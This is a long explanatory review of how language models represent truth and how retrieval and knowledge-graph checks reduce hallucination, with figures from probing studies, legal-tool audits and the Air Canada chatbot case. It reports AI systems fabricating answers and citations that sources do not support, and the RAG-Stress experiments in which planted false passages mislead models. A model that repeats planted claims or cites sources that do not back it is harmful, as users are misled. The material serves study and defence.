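Ravfogel and colleagues trained small transformers on sequences of two facts, such as "France, Paris, Japan, Tokyo", to show how a network can learn to track truth from text in which true and false statements cluster separately. They made both attributes correct in a share ρ of the sequences and drew both at random in the rest. A wrong first attribute therefore means that the second is random. With very many possible attributes, a model that uses this pattern lowers its average loss on the second attribute by −ρ log₂ ρ − (1−ρ) log₂(1−ρ) bits, which is one bit when half the sequences are correct and about 0.08 bits when 99% are.

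In the simplest network that Ravfogel and colleagues study, processing a country subtracts the country from an internal vector and adds its memorised capital. Processing a capital subtracts the capital and adds its country. If all the weights equal 1, "France, Paris" cancels out. "France, Rome" leaves four entries, for France, Paris, Italy and Rome, so the vector is longer. A normalisation step then divides the vector by its length, which makes the next prediction more confident after a true pair than after a false one. Ravfogel and colleagues prove that a linear probe can separate true pairs from false ones with this step but not without it.

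When they trained all the parameters of a one-layer network on 512 subjects, with 99% of sequences correct, it memorised the facts within about 1,000 batches of examples. The truth direction emerged quite abruptly, after about 7,500 batches. It still emerged when only 0.1% of the sequences were false, but not when none were. Like Karbasi and colleagues' detector, the network needed some errors, but nobody had to label them, because the errors came in pairs and this pairing supplied the information.

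Whether errors cluster this way in real text is less certain. Ravfogel and colleagues examined 2,913 news articles in which annotators had marked whether each event happened. Two events from the same article were both "certain-false" about twice as often as chance would predict. However, "certain-false" marks an event that the article reports as not having happened. A correct article can contain several such events, so the figure measures how denials cluster more than how errors do.

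### Negation, combination and questions

A probe that only detects which names often occur together would label "Paris is not in France" as true. Bao and colleagues therefore trained probes on affirmative statements and tested them on the negated versions.

The probes succeeded on none of the six topics with Llama-2-7B, four with each of Llama-2-13B and Llama-3.1-8B, five with Llama-3.1-70B, and all six with the instruction-tuned version of Llama-3.1-70B. Bao and colleagues infer that a consistent truth direction develops as models become more capable. Their standard for success was low, though, since they counted any AUROC above 0.5, and a probe could pass by ranking a true statement above a false one 51% of the time.

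Probes trained on single statements also transferred to statements joined by "and" or "or" in Llama-3.1-8B, although "or" was harder on three of the topics. They transferred to multiple-choice questions and short answers too. Few-shot prompts, which show the model worked examples before the question, generally improved the probes' accuracy. Getting three of five examples wrong made almost no difference, so the probes seem to respond to the final answer and not to the truthfulness of the whole prompt.

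The most practical test used TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions. Llama-3.1-8B gave 20 answers to each question, and 55.3% of them were correct overall. The probe accepted 80.3% of all the answers, and 64.1% of those it accepted were correct. For every 100 answers, it rejected about 16 of the 45 wrong ones and 4 of the 55 correct ones. The remaining 29 wrong answers made up more than a third of those it accepted. The probe needed labelled statements for training, but no external source when the model answered.

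### True, false and neither

A probe with two labels has to call a statement true or false even if the model has no information about it. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad (2026), in *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models*, argue that forcing this choice is a mistake that has distorted much of the research. They define a statement as true for a model if the model's knowledge from training supports it above some threshold, and false if that knowledge supports its negation above some threshold. If neither has enough support, the statement is "neither", so a lack of support for a statement does not count as support for its negation.

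They identify two more faulty assumptions. The first is that the model has learned the facts researchers use to label training statements. "The city of Bissau is in Congo" is false, but a model that never encountered Bissau has no basis for treating the statement as false. The second is that the last token, such as the full stop, is the right place to take activations from. Researchers usually use it, although the words that settle whether the statement is true may come earlier.

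Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad's probe examines every token and learns separate directions for true, false and neither. It then uses held-out labelled examples to convert its scores into a set of possible labels that contains the right one with a chosen probability. This guarantee assumes new statements resemble the held-out ones. They tested the probe on 16 open models with roughly 3 to 14 billion parameters, using statements about the locations of cities, the uses of medicines and the meanings of words. For the "neither" class, they invented names, as in "The city of Staakess is located in Marbate."

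The two-label probes often confidently classified these invented statements as true or false. The three-label probe did substantially better and transferred better between subjects. Its directions for true and false were not exact opposites. A measure of how many independent dimensions they span averaged 1.93 out of a possible 2, whereas exact opposites would have scored 1.

Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad also shifted activations just before the end of a statement and measured whether this affected the correct ending more than a random one of the same length. The standardised effect was 0.44 for their "true" direction and 0.16 for the older method of subtracting averages. Another older probe reached 0.41 despite transferring poorly, so a direction can influence what a model writes without being a reliable guide to truth.

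The separate "neither" direction counts against Ackermann and Emanuilov's claim that "I do not know" has no internal correlate. However, a probe tested on invented cities may be detecting unfamiliar names rather than missing knowledge. A model asked for Adam Kalai's birthday may have learned the name well and lack only the date. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad accept that invented names need further validation as a substitute for real ignorance.

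A statement can also fail because it describes something impossible. In *When Language Describes the Impossible* (August 2026), Lee tested Gemma 3 4B, a small Google model, on 85 statements in 17 families. One family included a statement about a figure that is both a perfect square and a perfect circle, along with a coherent control, "A square is drawn inside a circle." Lee kept whole families out of the probe's training data so that it could not succeed by recognising a reworded example. The probe separated coherent statements from the rest with a balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on the two groups) of 0.79. Classifiers using only the length or wording of the statements scored between 0.49 and 0.54.

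The model therefore seems to have some internal sign of contradiction, contrary to what *Incentives or Ontology?* claims. But Lee included no ordinary falsehoods such as "Paris is in Spain", so the experiment can't show whether the model distinguishes false statements from impossible ones. Lee also wrote all the coherent statements as controls, and the probe may have picked up some other difference between them and the problem cases.

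### Truth or agreement

Reliable sources agree on whether each statement about cities or chemical elements in a typical probe dataset is true. A direction that tracks truth and one that tracks agreement with most of the training text would therefore give nearly the same results. Bao and colleagues think their probes probably capture an overlap between widely accepted beliefs and facts. Ravfogel and colleagues describe what models encode as "consistency with the majority of examples in the training data". To distinguish truth from agreement with the training text, researchers would need statements about which common belief is wrong, with labels from measurements or records.

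The Air Canada chatbot's answer is one of these difficult cases. A probe could judge the after-travel claim only from what the model had learned about bereavement fares. If the training text mostly described airlines that accept late applications, or an outdated policy, the probe might well label the claim true. For the 90-day claim, the best result would be "neither", and the system could then abstain. If a developer put Air Canada's rule in the prompt, a probe might detect the conflict, since Bao and colleagues found that their probes transferred to questions about a supplied text and to summaries of one. But the rule would then be an external source.

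Adding text to a prompt can also change the direction itself. For a LLaMA model on four datasets, *How Context Shapes Truth* (2026) found that the difference between true and false vectors became 1.27 to 1.89 times as large when only one of the two groups had context. The extra text alone may explain part of this increase. Even so, a threshold that a developer set on bare statements may not work for statements with documents attached.

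A model could represent truth perfectly and still write false statements. In the toy networks of Ravfogel and colleagues, the truth signal lowers the training loss partly by making the network less likely to give the correct attribute after a false one, which helps it continue false text with more false text. Llama-3-8B behaved similarly, assigning the correct answer a probability about 4.5 times lower after two false sentences than after true ones.

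Models also use this information poorly when asked to classify a statement. In Lee's experiment, Gemma's classifications had a balanced accuracy of 0.67, compared with 0.79 for the probe on its activations, because Gemma called 58 of the 85 statements paradoxes. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad found that models tended to overuse one label when answering a multiple-choice question about a statement.

Timing may partly explain why what a model writes differs from what it represents internally. "The city of Riga is in" is neither true nor false until the next word is added, so a probe applied at the end of the sentence can assess that word only after the model has generated it. A separate program can still use the probe's result to discard the sentence or have the model try again. That program is a truth constraint outside the model, although it uses information from inside it.

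### Separating "true" from "said"

Developers could try to separate truth from agreement in the training data, rather than look for truth inside a finished model. LawZero, a nonprofit research organisation founded by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, has proposed a system of this kind called Scientist AI. *The Scientist AI* (Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) starts from the fact that even a false statement provides true information, namely that somebody made it. For example, Ptolemy was wrong that the Sun revolves around the Earth, but it is true that he wrote it.

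Their method, contextualization, would rewrite the training text to include this information. A web page saying that the Earth is flat would become a record that a particular author made that claim at a particular time. If such pages flooded the internet, a conventional model would learn to repeat the claim. Fornasiere and colleagues expect that a model trained on the records would instead learn more about the people who write such pages.

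*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) reserves plain factual wording for direct measurements, executed computations, proven statements and hypotheses. When a record reports that someone asserted X, the system must consider "X is true" as a possible explanation, so the truth of X becomes an unknown for the model to estimate. According to LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI*, the central model, the Predictor, learns to estimate the probability that a statement is true, whereas a language model first learns which words come next.

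The strength of the evidence from repeated assertions depends on why the sources made them, as well as how many there are. Suppose claim X has a 50% probability of being true, and a source would assert it with 90% probability if it were true and 30% if it were false. By Bayes' rule, one assertion raises the probability of X to 75%. A second, equally reliable source that checked X independently raises it to 90%, but one that merely copied the first leaves it at 75%. Authors who would call the Earth flat whatever its shape provide no evidence about its shape, even if there are many of them.

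In the Air Canada case, the data would record that the chatbot gave one rule and the linked page gave another. The Predictor would have to estimate which rule was the real policy, perhaps from records of refunds staff approved.

The proposal still depends on external sources, because somebody has to decide which records count as measurements or proofs, and these records help fix what "true" means. In subjects where almost all the text consists of people's claims, the Predictor might treat "X is true" as meaning that most sources assert X. Bengio and colleagues assume that it won't, because a single fact can explain many separate assertions more simply than imitation can. But a shared misconception can also explain many assertions at once, and they acknowledge that their assumption needs empirical validation. They also acknowledge that the Predictor could have internal beliefs it cannot express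 in words, which its stated probabilities would leave out.

Their claims about accuracy apply in the limit of enough data and computation. An "honest" Predictor, in their sense, can still be wrong if its data are poor. Their main theorem concerns the probability that training produces a dangerous Predictor, and it relies on assumptions about the training process. They list requirements for contextualization but give no completed algorithm. Fornasiere and colleagues wrote in March 2026 that they were evaluating each component at increasing scales, but their overview gives no results. An informative experiment would add thousands of copies of a known falsehood to the training text, mark each with its source, and measure how far the Predictor's probability for it rises.

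## Grounding answers in retrieved documents

A probe can draw only on what a model learned in training. Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) brings in outside text when a user asks a question. A search program finds passages that look relevant, the system adds them to the prompt, and the model then writes its answer. Lewis, Perez and colleagues (2020) named the method in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks*, and it has become a standard way to ground answers in a source.

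### From question to citation

Developers first split the documents into short passages and compute a vector, a list of numbers, for each one. Lewis and colleagues cut a December 2018 copy of Wikipedia into 21 million passages of 100 words. When a question arrives, a neural network computes a vector for it too. Developers train the network so that a question's vector is similar to the vectors of passages that answer it.

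The search program scores each passage by multiplying its vector and the question's vector entry by entry and adding up the products. For a question at (1, 1), a passage at (2, 1) scores 3 and a passage at (1, 1) scores 2. The program keeps the highest-scoring passages, often five or ten. Many systems then filter out passages that look irrelevant. The score measures how well a passage matches the question, so a false passage can score as high as a true one.

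The system puts the remaining passages in the prompt beside the question, and the model generates an answer one token at a time, as it would without them. Some products also attach citations, which link parts of the answer to documents, but a system can attach a citation to a sentence that the cited document doesn't support.

Searching once, before the model starts writing, works poorly when one fact is needed to find another. To work out how old the architect of the Sydney Opera House was when it opened, a system has to identify the architect before it can look up his date of birth. *SoK*, a survey of the field by Mishra, Niroula and colleagues (2026), describes "agentic" systems that handle such questions. At each step, the model chooses whether to search, reason, use another tool or stop, and the system adds the result to a working memory that guides the next choice. This lets the model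 correct a bad search, but an early mistake can also stay in the memory and misdirect later steps.

### How a document changes the odds

Lewis and colleagues describe the probability of an answer with this formula:

p(y|x) ≈ Σ p(z|x) · p(y|x,z)

- x is the question and y is a possible answer.
- z is one of the retrieved passages, and Σ adds up the results for all of them.
- p(z|x) is the weight the search program gives the passage. It is proportional to e raised to the power of the passage's score.
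- p(y|x,z) is the probability that the model writes y when it has the question and that passage.

The scores of 3 and 2 above give weights of 73% and 27%. Suppose the higher-scoring passage contains Air Canada's rule against applying after travel, and the other doesn't mention the subject. Suppose also that the model answers correctly 90% of the time when it has the rule, and 20% of the time when it has the other passage or no passage. Retrieval then raises the chance of a right answer from 20% to 0.73 × 0.9 + 0.27 × 0.2, or about 71%. The other 29% or so of answers are wrong or evasive.

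Most of what the model writes may still come from its parameters. In another version of the formula, the weights on the passages can change with every token. When this version wrote a quiz question about Ernest Hemingway, one passage had a high weight at the start of the title *The Sun Also Rises* and another at the start of *A Farewell to Arms*, but the weights evened out after the first token of each title. Lewis and colleagues suggest that the model could complete the titles from its parameters, and it did so when they gave it "The Sun" without any passages.

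Later systems usually drop the sum. *A Systematic Review of Key Retrieval-Augmented Generation (RAG) Systems* (2025) traces the change to a 2021 design that joins the passages and gives them all to the model at once. The model can then combine information from them, but nobody can read off how much weight it gave each one.

In either design, a retrieved document changes how likely each output is but doesn't rule any out. A language model's last step converts scores into probabilities with a function that gives every token a probability above zero. Developers often discard the least likely tokens, but a false token may be likely enough to remain. An instruction to answer only from the documents is also just text in the prompt, so it too only changes the probabilities. Blocking a false claim requires a separate component, such as the Licensing Oracle.

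### How much retrieval reduces errors

The clearest evidence comes from running the same model with and without retrieved documents. Lewis and colleagues did this with BART, a model with 400 million parameters, on FEVER, a test in which the system labels a claim as supported by Wikipedia, refuted by it, or impossible to settle from it. Retrieval reduced the error rate from 36% to 27.5%, or by about a quarter. In a version that offered only "supported" and "refuted", it reduced the error rate from 18.9% to 10.5%, or by 44%.

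In *Mitigating LLM Hallucinations through Domain-Grounded Tiered Retrieval*, Haque, Mehdi and colleagues (2026) tested a more elaborate system built on Llama 3.1 8B. It answers from memory if its confidence is high enough. Otherwise it searches trusted archives, then the open web, and returns an apology if it finds no support. Another model compared its answers with those of Llama alone on 650 questions. It rated the system's answers better on 83.7% of questions about who held a post between two dates, and on 78.0% of questions about world statistics. Because these figures only compare the two sets of answers, they don't give an error rate. Although the system checked for support before answering, it scored only 79% to 86% for how well the retrieved text supported its factual answers.

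LexisNexis advertised "100% hallucination-free linked legal citations" for its research tool Lexis+ AI. In *Hallucination-Free?*, Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2024) tested it along with two Thomson Reuters tools, Westlaw AI-Assisted Research and Ask Practical Law AI. They gave the tools more than 200 preregistered legal questions and reviewed the answers by hand. They finished testing by June 2024, so the results describe the tools as they were then.

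An answer counted as a hallucination if it contained false information or wrongly claimed that a source supported it. The three legal research tools hallucinated on 17% to 33% of the questions, and GPT-4 without a legal database did worse. Westlaw's tool had the highest rate of the three, nearly twice that of the other two. It was accurate on 42% of questions, compared with 65% for Lexis+ AI. Ask Practical Law AI gave incomplete answers to more than 60% of questions, which kept its hallucination rate low. If it hallucinated on about 17% of all questions, then more than two in five of its complete answers were hallucinations, compared with about one in five for Lexis+ AI.

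Users also expect current sources for news. The European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an association of public broadcasters, and the BBC audited answers about the news from ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. EBU (2025) reports major accuracy problems in 20% of the answers, including invented details and outdated information, and serious sourcing problems in 31%. The full report by BBC/EBU found at least one significant problem in 45% of the answers. The rate for Gemini was 76%, mostly because of its sourcing. In the BBC's part of the test, the overall rate fell from 51% in an earlier round to 37%.

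The audit did not compare the assistants with and without retrieval, and companies have replaced the models behind them since 2025. It does show that widely used products made many errors even with access to sources. Retrieval can remove a substantial share of a model's errors, but the share depends on the model, the questions and the documents. The controlled figure of a quarter to a half comes from a small, old model.

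### When the passage is missing

A search can fail because no document contains the answer, because the document ranks too low, or because the developer split the text so that a rule and its exception are in different passages. The model still generates a response. When none of the retrieved passages contained the answer to a question, Lewis and colleagues' system answered correctly 11.8% of the time and incorrectly the rest of the time. For the correct answers, it must have used what the model had learned in training, or clues in the passages.

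A question may also have no answer because it rests on a mistake. Magesh and colleagues describe a question that wrongly assumed Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg had not joined the US Supreme Court's decision legalising same-sex marriage. The tool Ask Practical Law AI did not correct the assumption and added more false information about the case. Haque and colleagues found the same weakness in their own system. In one of their tests, 39% of the questions contained a false or unsettled assumption. A search on such a question usually returns documents on the same subject, which give the model material for an answer it should not give.

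Developers can avoid missing some passages by putting every document in the prompt. *Scalable and Reliable Evaluation of AI Knowledge Retrieval Systems* (Roig, 2025) tested how well this works with a benchmark called RIKER. Roig, who works at Kamiwaza AI, filled a database with invented people, leases and staff reviews, then generated documents from it, so the right answers were known without human labelling. Some questions asked about people or details that appeared nowhere in the documents, so any specific answer to them was a fabrication.

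The table shows the share of these questions for which a model invented an answer, at three prompt lengths ranging from 110 to 637 documents.

| Model | 32,000 tokens | 128,000 tokens | 200,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-4.6 | 10.2% | 22.9% | 78.6% |
| Qwen3-Coder-480B | 6.8% | 15.8% | 24.1% |
| Llama-4-Maverick | 28.4% | 47.1% | 48.9% |
| Mistral-Large-3 | 28.4% | 40.0% | 36.4% |
| Qwen3-235B | 34.1% | 20.0% | 24.5% |
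| Qwen3-Next-80B | 40.9% | 9.6% | 15.2% |

Fabrication didn't rise steadily with length. Of the 11 models that Roig tested at all three lengths, four fabricated more at 200,000 tokens than at 32,000, and seven fabricated less. The figures for the shortest prompts are uncertain because only about 11 of the 110 questions tested for fabrication, although each model answered them eight times. Overall accuracy fell for all 11 models, by 11 to 56 points.

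A model can be good at finding facts in documents and still fabricate answers when the documents contain none. With the shortest prompts, Qwen3-Next-80B answered 91.4% of questions about a single document correctly but fabricated answers to 40.9% of the unanswerable ones. Qwen3-Coder-480B answered fewer single-document questions correctly (84.5%) but fabricated far less often. The tests included no models from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google.

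Questions that require many documents are a problem for both approaches. If a landlord has 30 leases and the search returns ten passages, the model cannot count the leases correctly except by luck. In Roig's tests, the best model got 80.8% of such counts, sums and comparisons right when all the documents were in a 128,000-token prompt.

### Wrong, stale and planted sources

A model that follows its documents faithfully will repeat their errors, including statements that were once correct. Lewis and colleagues could update their system without retraining the model by replacing its copy of Wikipedia, but a copy is out of date as soon as something changes. Deleting old documents isn't always an option either. In an early trial that Magesh and colleagues left out of their results, Lexis+ AI applied the "undue burden" standard from *Planned Parenthood v. Casey*, a Supreme Court decision on abortion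 that the court had overruled in 2022. A legal database has to keep such decisions because lawyers need to read them, and nothing in the text of *Casey* shows that it no longer applies.

Other documents are false because an attacker wrote them for the model to repeat. The attack works only if the search returns the attacker's passage for the expected question and the model then repeats its claim. If the passage reaches the prompt in half of all searches and the model repeats the claim in a fifth of those cases, the attack changes 10% of the answers.

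Zhou, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *RAG-Stress*, measured how often models adopt such a claim. They first asked 15 systems questions without documents and noted which ones each system answered correctly. They then took a passage that supported the correct answer and edited one statement to support a specific wrong answer, such as by replacing the video game series *Tomb Raider* with *Uncharted*. They told the system either that it could overrule the text from its own knowledge (the permissive instruction) or that it should treat documents as the main source of truth even if they seemed mistaken (the strict instruction). In the video game example, one system kept the right answer under the permissive instruction but switched to *Uncharted* under the strict one.

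The table shows averages for a set of trivia questions. "Misled" is the share of questions that a system had answered correctly by itself but answered with the planted error after reading the edited text. "Correct" is its accuracy on all the questions when given the unedited text.

| Systems | Correct, permissive | Correct, strict | Misled, permissive | Misled, strict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seven commercial-scale models, such as GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 4.6 | 90.3% | 90.2% | 9.8% | 21.9% |
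| Four small open models | 78.5% | 79.0% | 24.5% | 37.0% |
| Four models trained to search | 83.3% | 83.2% | 37.6% | 48.0% |

The strict instruction more than doubled the rate at which the largest models repeated the error, and it barely improved accuracy when the text was right. In a separate test of two small models on 500 questions, it raised the rate by 14.0 and 9.7 points without clearly helping the models fix answers they had got wrong on their own. The pattern held for medical exam questions. On the American ones, incorrect text misled the seven large models 11.1% of the time under the permissive instruction and 24.0% under the strict one.

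Claude Opus 4.6 was the hardest to mislead on the trivia questions, with averages of 5.9% and 15.9%, and the models trained to search were the easiest to mislead. This is a concern for agentic systems, but Zhou and colleagues caution that the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the training. Each system's rate also covers a different set of questions. The study fixed the text in advance and turned off live searching. A system that could search again might find a page that exposes the error, or another that repeats it.

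### When sources conflict with memory or each other

Even when told to trust the text, the seven large models did not adopt the planted error in 78% of cases. This resistance was useful because the models were right and the text was wrong. But if a model has learned an outdated rule and the text contains the new one, the same resistance preserves the model's error, and the model has no direct way to tell which situation it is in.

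Magesh and colleagues suggest that a model may follow a general legal rule even when the search returns an exception to it. The model may have been trained on far more text about the rule than about the exception.

The documents may also disagree with each other. In law, the right choice depends on which court decided, where and when, but a similarity search doesn't account for these unless the developer adds them. Similarity is also a poor way to detect disagreement. Two passages that differ only in the word "not" share nearly all their vocabulary, so they can be scored as agreeing closely. Shen (2026), in *Evidence Graph Consistency in Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, scored the agreement between retrieved passages by comparing their vectors. Taken over all models, the scores were much the same for answers with and without hallucinations.

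A model may instead respond to features of the text that are unrelated to reliability. Under the strict instruction, the 15 systems in *RAG-Stress* adopted the planted error in 37.0% of cases when it was near the end of the text and 30.3% when it was near the middle. Zhou and colleagues checked this on 300 questions with two models and also found a gap, this time of about ten points. They moved the error within one text, so the result doesn't establish that the order of separate documents matters. But a statement's position is not evidence of whether it is true, so a sound conflict policy would not depend on it.

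### Citations that do not support the answer

Even when the retrieved passage is correct, current and relevant, the model can write something the passage doesn't support. For RAGTruth, a collection that Shen reanalysed, people read 5,767 answers from six models and marked any words that the retrieved passages contradicted or gave no basis for. They found such words in 29.6% of the answers. The rate was 51.2% for Llama-2-7B and 4.4% for GPT-4. All six models are now old, so the range matters more than the average. It suggests that better models keep much closer to their sources.

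The errors are often small and specific. Jia, Fang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Evidence-Aligned Entity Verification for Hallucination Detection in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* that a model's sentence can match the retrieved passage except for an invented name, date or quantity, even when the passage contains the right one. A reader who skims the passage for familiar words will probably miss the error.

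Programs can make the same mistake. Shen's method counts a sentence as covered if its vector is similar enough to a passage's vector. Annotators had marked one GPT-4 answer, about cleaning under a laptop keyboard, as a hallucination, but it got the highest possible score because its wording followed the passages closely. On average, GPT-4's hallucinated answers scored higher than its supported ones. But at GPT-4's error rate, the test set would contain only about six of its hallucinated answers, so this is weak evidence about the model in general.

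A citation can fail in several ways, and a check for one may miss the others. The toolkit that BBC/EBU published with the news audit lists invented sources and links, wrong or unverifiable claims about sourcing, and stories credited to the wrong outlet. A program can detect a dead link by trying to open it, but detecting a false claim about a real source requires reading the source. For example, when Magesh and colleagues queried Westlaw's tool, its answer claimed that a paragraph in the Federal Rules of Bankruptcy Procedure made certain deadlines jurisdictional, meaning that a court cannot extend them. The rules are real, but they contain no such paragraph.

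This also explains how a company could promise "hallucination-free linked legal citations" for a tool that hallucinates. The promise about links may be accurate if every link opens a real case, but a lawyer who relies on the answer also needs the case to support it and to be good law.

### The Air Canada claims

Nobody outside Air Canada knows whether its chatbot retrieved any documents, so any example of applying retrieval to the three claims has to be hypothetical. Suppose a system searches the airline's website with the question "Can I apply for a bereavement fare after I have travelled?"

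The fare claim is easy. Almost any passage about bereavement travel will mention the reduced fares, and the model will probably repeat this correctly.

Whether the model gets the after-travel claim right depends largely on whether the search returns the sentence that excludes late requests. If the developer has split the page into short passages, the system may retrieve the one that introduces the fares and miss the one with the exclusion. The model would then have to answer from memory. If the exclusion is in the prompt, the model is much more likely to answer correctly, but it can still write that late applications are welcome.

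Like Roig's questions about missing details, the 90-day claim concerns something the documents don't state. The stored rule sets no deadline, so the right reply is that the policy doesn't give one. A search might return a page about ordinary refunds that mentions 90 days, and the model could apply that limit to bereavement fares, basing its claim on a real source that doesn't cover them.

In the actual exchange, the chatbot linked to the bereavement page, which was close to giving a citation. The page was real, current and on the right subject, but it contradicted the answer. In the text that the Civil Resolution Tribunal quoted, the link is in the sentence saying that reduced fares exist, and the false claim comes later. The answer would have passed a check that the link worked or that the page shared vocabulary with it. Only comparing the chatbot's claim about requests made after travel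 with the page's sentence about late requests would have caught the error.

### Support and truth

Jia and colleagues define a detector that accepts an answer if the retrieved evidence supports it, and they treat this as a test of factual accuracy. But evidence can support a false answer. The edited passage, for example, fully supports the answer *Uncharted*, which is false. A strict check for support can also reject true answers, and it would have rejected any of the right answers Lewis and colleagues' system gave without a supporting passage that the documents did not back.

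A supported claim is true only if the passage is true and applies to the case in question. Suppose the passages are true and applicable for 95% of answers, and 90% of answers follow from their passages. The two kinds of failure can affect at most 15% of answers, so at least 85% are true. Better citation checking can reduce only the 10% that don't follow from their passages. To reduce the 5% whose passages are false or don't apply, somebody has to check the documents against a record or the world.

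Air Canada's defence shows why the choice of document matters. Besides the web page, the airline relied on its Domestic Tariff, the contract terms for its flights, but it only described the tariff to the tribunal. Rivers refused to accept the description without the document. A retrieval system with access to the chatbot's script, the web page and the tariff would need a policy for handling conflicts between them, and it couldn't derive that policy from how closely each document matched Moffatt's question.

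## Checking claims against a knowledge graph or registry

In November 2025, Ackermann and Emanuilov presented the Licensing Oracle, which is designed to block unsupported claims. Retrieval alone cannot do this. They tested the oracle on questions about US rivers and concluded that it is necessary and sufficient for preventing hallucinations about structured knowledge.

### How the Licensing Oracle works

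The oracle's knowledge graph contains 118,047 triples about 9,538 rivers, mostly from DBpedia, a public database of facts extracted from Wikipedia. One triple gives the length of the Colorado River as 2,334,000 metres.

Given a question, the system retrieves the part of the graph within three links of the relevant river. The language model receives this subgraph with the question and writes an answer. A second program extracts the answer's claims as triples. From "Colorado River is 2334 km long", it produces the subject "Colorado River", the relation "length" and the object "2334000".

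The oracle then looks for each triple in the graph. If the triple is there, the oracle checks it against rules in SHACL, a standard language for stating constraints on graph data. The user sees the answer only if every triple passes both checks. Otherwise, the system discards the whole answer and replies "I don't know".

The paper lists seven rules, though the graph's data card, which s-emanuilov published as *Rivers Knowledge Graph with Formal Ontology and Constraints*, counts 15. Under the paper's rules, for example, a river's length must be positive, its source must be higher than its mouth, and its tributaries must themselves be rivers. The rules exclude impossible values but not ordinary errors. A length of 2,500 km for the Colorado would satisfy all seven, so only the search for the triple can catch that error.

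The order of the tests also limits the rules to catching errors in the graph itself, because a claim reaches them only if the graph already contains it.

Rules can be wrong too. For a second test, on philosophers, Ackermann and Emanuilov mention a rule that an influence must fit the two people's dates, for example by requiring their lifespans to overlap. An overlap requirement, enforced literally, would reject the true claim that Aristotle influenced Thomas Aquinas, who was born more than 1,500 years after Aristotle died.

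### What the experiment measured

The river questions were multiple-choice with five options, so random guessing would get about 20% right. Ackermann and Emanuilov ran each system once.

| System | Questions | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 4,208 | 42.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 12,174 | 50.1% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 7,839 | 16.7% |
| Gemma 3 4B, further trained on the facts | 17,725 | 8.5% |
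| Gemma 3 4B, further trained to abstain | 17,725 | 8.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite with ordinary retrieval | 23,781 | 89.5% |
| Graph retrieval with the oracle | 16,626 | 89.1% |

The oracle also scored 89.0% on 595 questions about philosophers. It was no more accurate than ordinary retrieval, so the case for it depends on four other metrics.

| Metric | What it measures | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Abstention precision | Of all abstentions, the share where the graph did not support the claim | 100% |
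| False-answer rate on non-entailed claims | Of all questions the graph does not settle, the share that got a wrong answer | 0% |
| Licensed-answer accuracy | Of the answers released to questions the graph settles, the share that were correct | 100% |
| Constraint violation rejection rate | Of all claims that break a rule, the share that the oracle rejected | 50% |

In the oracle run, 1,818 of the 16,626 questions got no correct answer. If the figures are correct, the system must have abstained on all of them, because a wrong answer would have lowered the licensed-answer accuracy if the graph settles the question and raised the false-answer rate if it doesn't.

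It is unclear whether these abstentions deprived users of available answers, because the first metric's formula counts questions while the text beside it refers to claims. If the metric counts questions, the graph contained no answer to any of the 1,818, and the model answered all the others correctly. If it counts claims, the 1,818 may include questions that the graph could answer but the model got wrong. In those cases, the oracle would have correctly blocked the claim, but the user would have missed an available answer. The paper's conclusion mentions "false abstentions", which fits the second reading better.

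On that reading, the perfect score results largely from the design. The oracle abstains when a claim is missing from the graph, and the metric counts those abstentions as appropriate. The questions also came from structured river data like the graph's, so the same error could appear in both the graph and the answer key.

Perfect abstention precision doesn't guarantee that no false claims get through, although Ackermann and Emanuilov say it does. A system that abstains once, correctly, and answers every other question wrongly would also score 100%. Their later paper, *Incentives or Ontology?*, instead describes the metric as the correctness of the answers the oracle permitted, which is closer to licensed-answer accuracy.

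The 50% rejection rate is harder to interpret. A rule-breaking claim that was missing from the graph should have failed the first test, even without the rules. Either the graph contained claims that broke its own rules, or Ackermann and Emanuilov tested the rules separately. They don't say which, or how many rule-breaking claims they tried.

Even so, the oracle may have an advantage. Ordinary retrieval could not abstain, so presumably about 10.5% of its answers were wrong. The oracle instead replied "I don't know" at about the same rate. If each error subtracted one point, as in one of Kalai and colleagues' tests, ordinary retrieval would score 79 points per 100 questions and the oracle 89.

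The experiment doesn't show how much of this difference comes from the check. The ordinary system received five text passages and the oracle's model received a subgraph, and no run used the subgraph without the check. The systems also answered different numbers of questions. The data set had 17,726 questions, but the retrieval run covered 23,781, which the paper does not explain. Each run had thousands of questions, so differences between the question sets could affect the results more than chance does.

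### Whether the oracle is necessary and sufficient

The evidence that an oracle is necessary comes mainly from the failure of the further-trained Gemma models. But these models scored less than half of what random guessing would achieve, even though Ackermann and Emanuilov trained the factual version on the entire data set before testing it. A score that low suggests a fault in the training, the output format or the marking, so it is weak evidence of what training can achieve in general. Ackermann and Emanuilov also concede that "alternative architectural approaches remain possible", which is hard to reconcile with calling the oracle necessary.

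The claim that it is sufficient holds only if the extracted claims match what the answer says and the graph is right.

Ackermann and Emanuilov assumed perfect extraction in their evaluation. In their published procedure, the oracle tests only extracted claims, so a false claim that the extractor misses reaches the user. If the extractor finds no claims, the system releases the whole answer. Errors can also block true claims. In the paper's examples, the graph stores the Colorado's length as "2334000.0" and the extractor produces "2334000". These don't match as text, so the program has to convert both to numbers before comparing them.

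Ambiguous names cause similar problems. A second Colorado River runs through Texas, and the oracle has no way to determine which one the user means. The oracle also checks triples one at a time, so it would block a correct comparison of two rivers' lengths if the graph contained both lengths but no triple stating that one river is longer.

A language model also supplied about 15% of the graph's attributes, mostly alternative names and some measurements missing from DBpedia. Ackermann and Emanuilov acknowledge that this may be circular, since the oracle then checks a model's claims against output from another model.

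Error rates in two larger knowledge bases suggest how many of these attributes might be false. *GPTKB v1.5* (2025) contains 100 million triples written by GPT-4.1. An automated check of 1,000 rated 75.5% true and 19.5% false, and a manual check of 100 found 14% false. For a newer version, *GPTKB 2.0* (2026), people checked a sample of 200 and rated 94.5% true and 2.0% false. If the model-written river attributes had error rates in this range, between 0.3% and 2.9% of all the attributes would be false. The oracle would approve any false attribute that a model repeated, unless it broke a rule.

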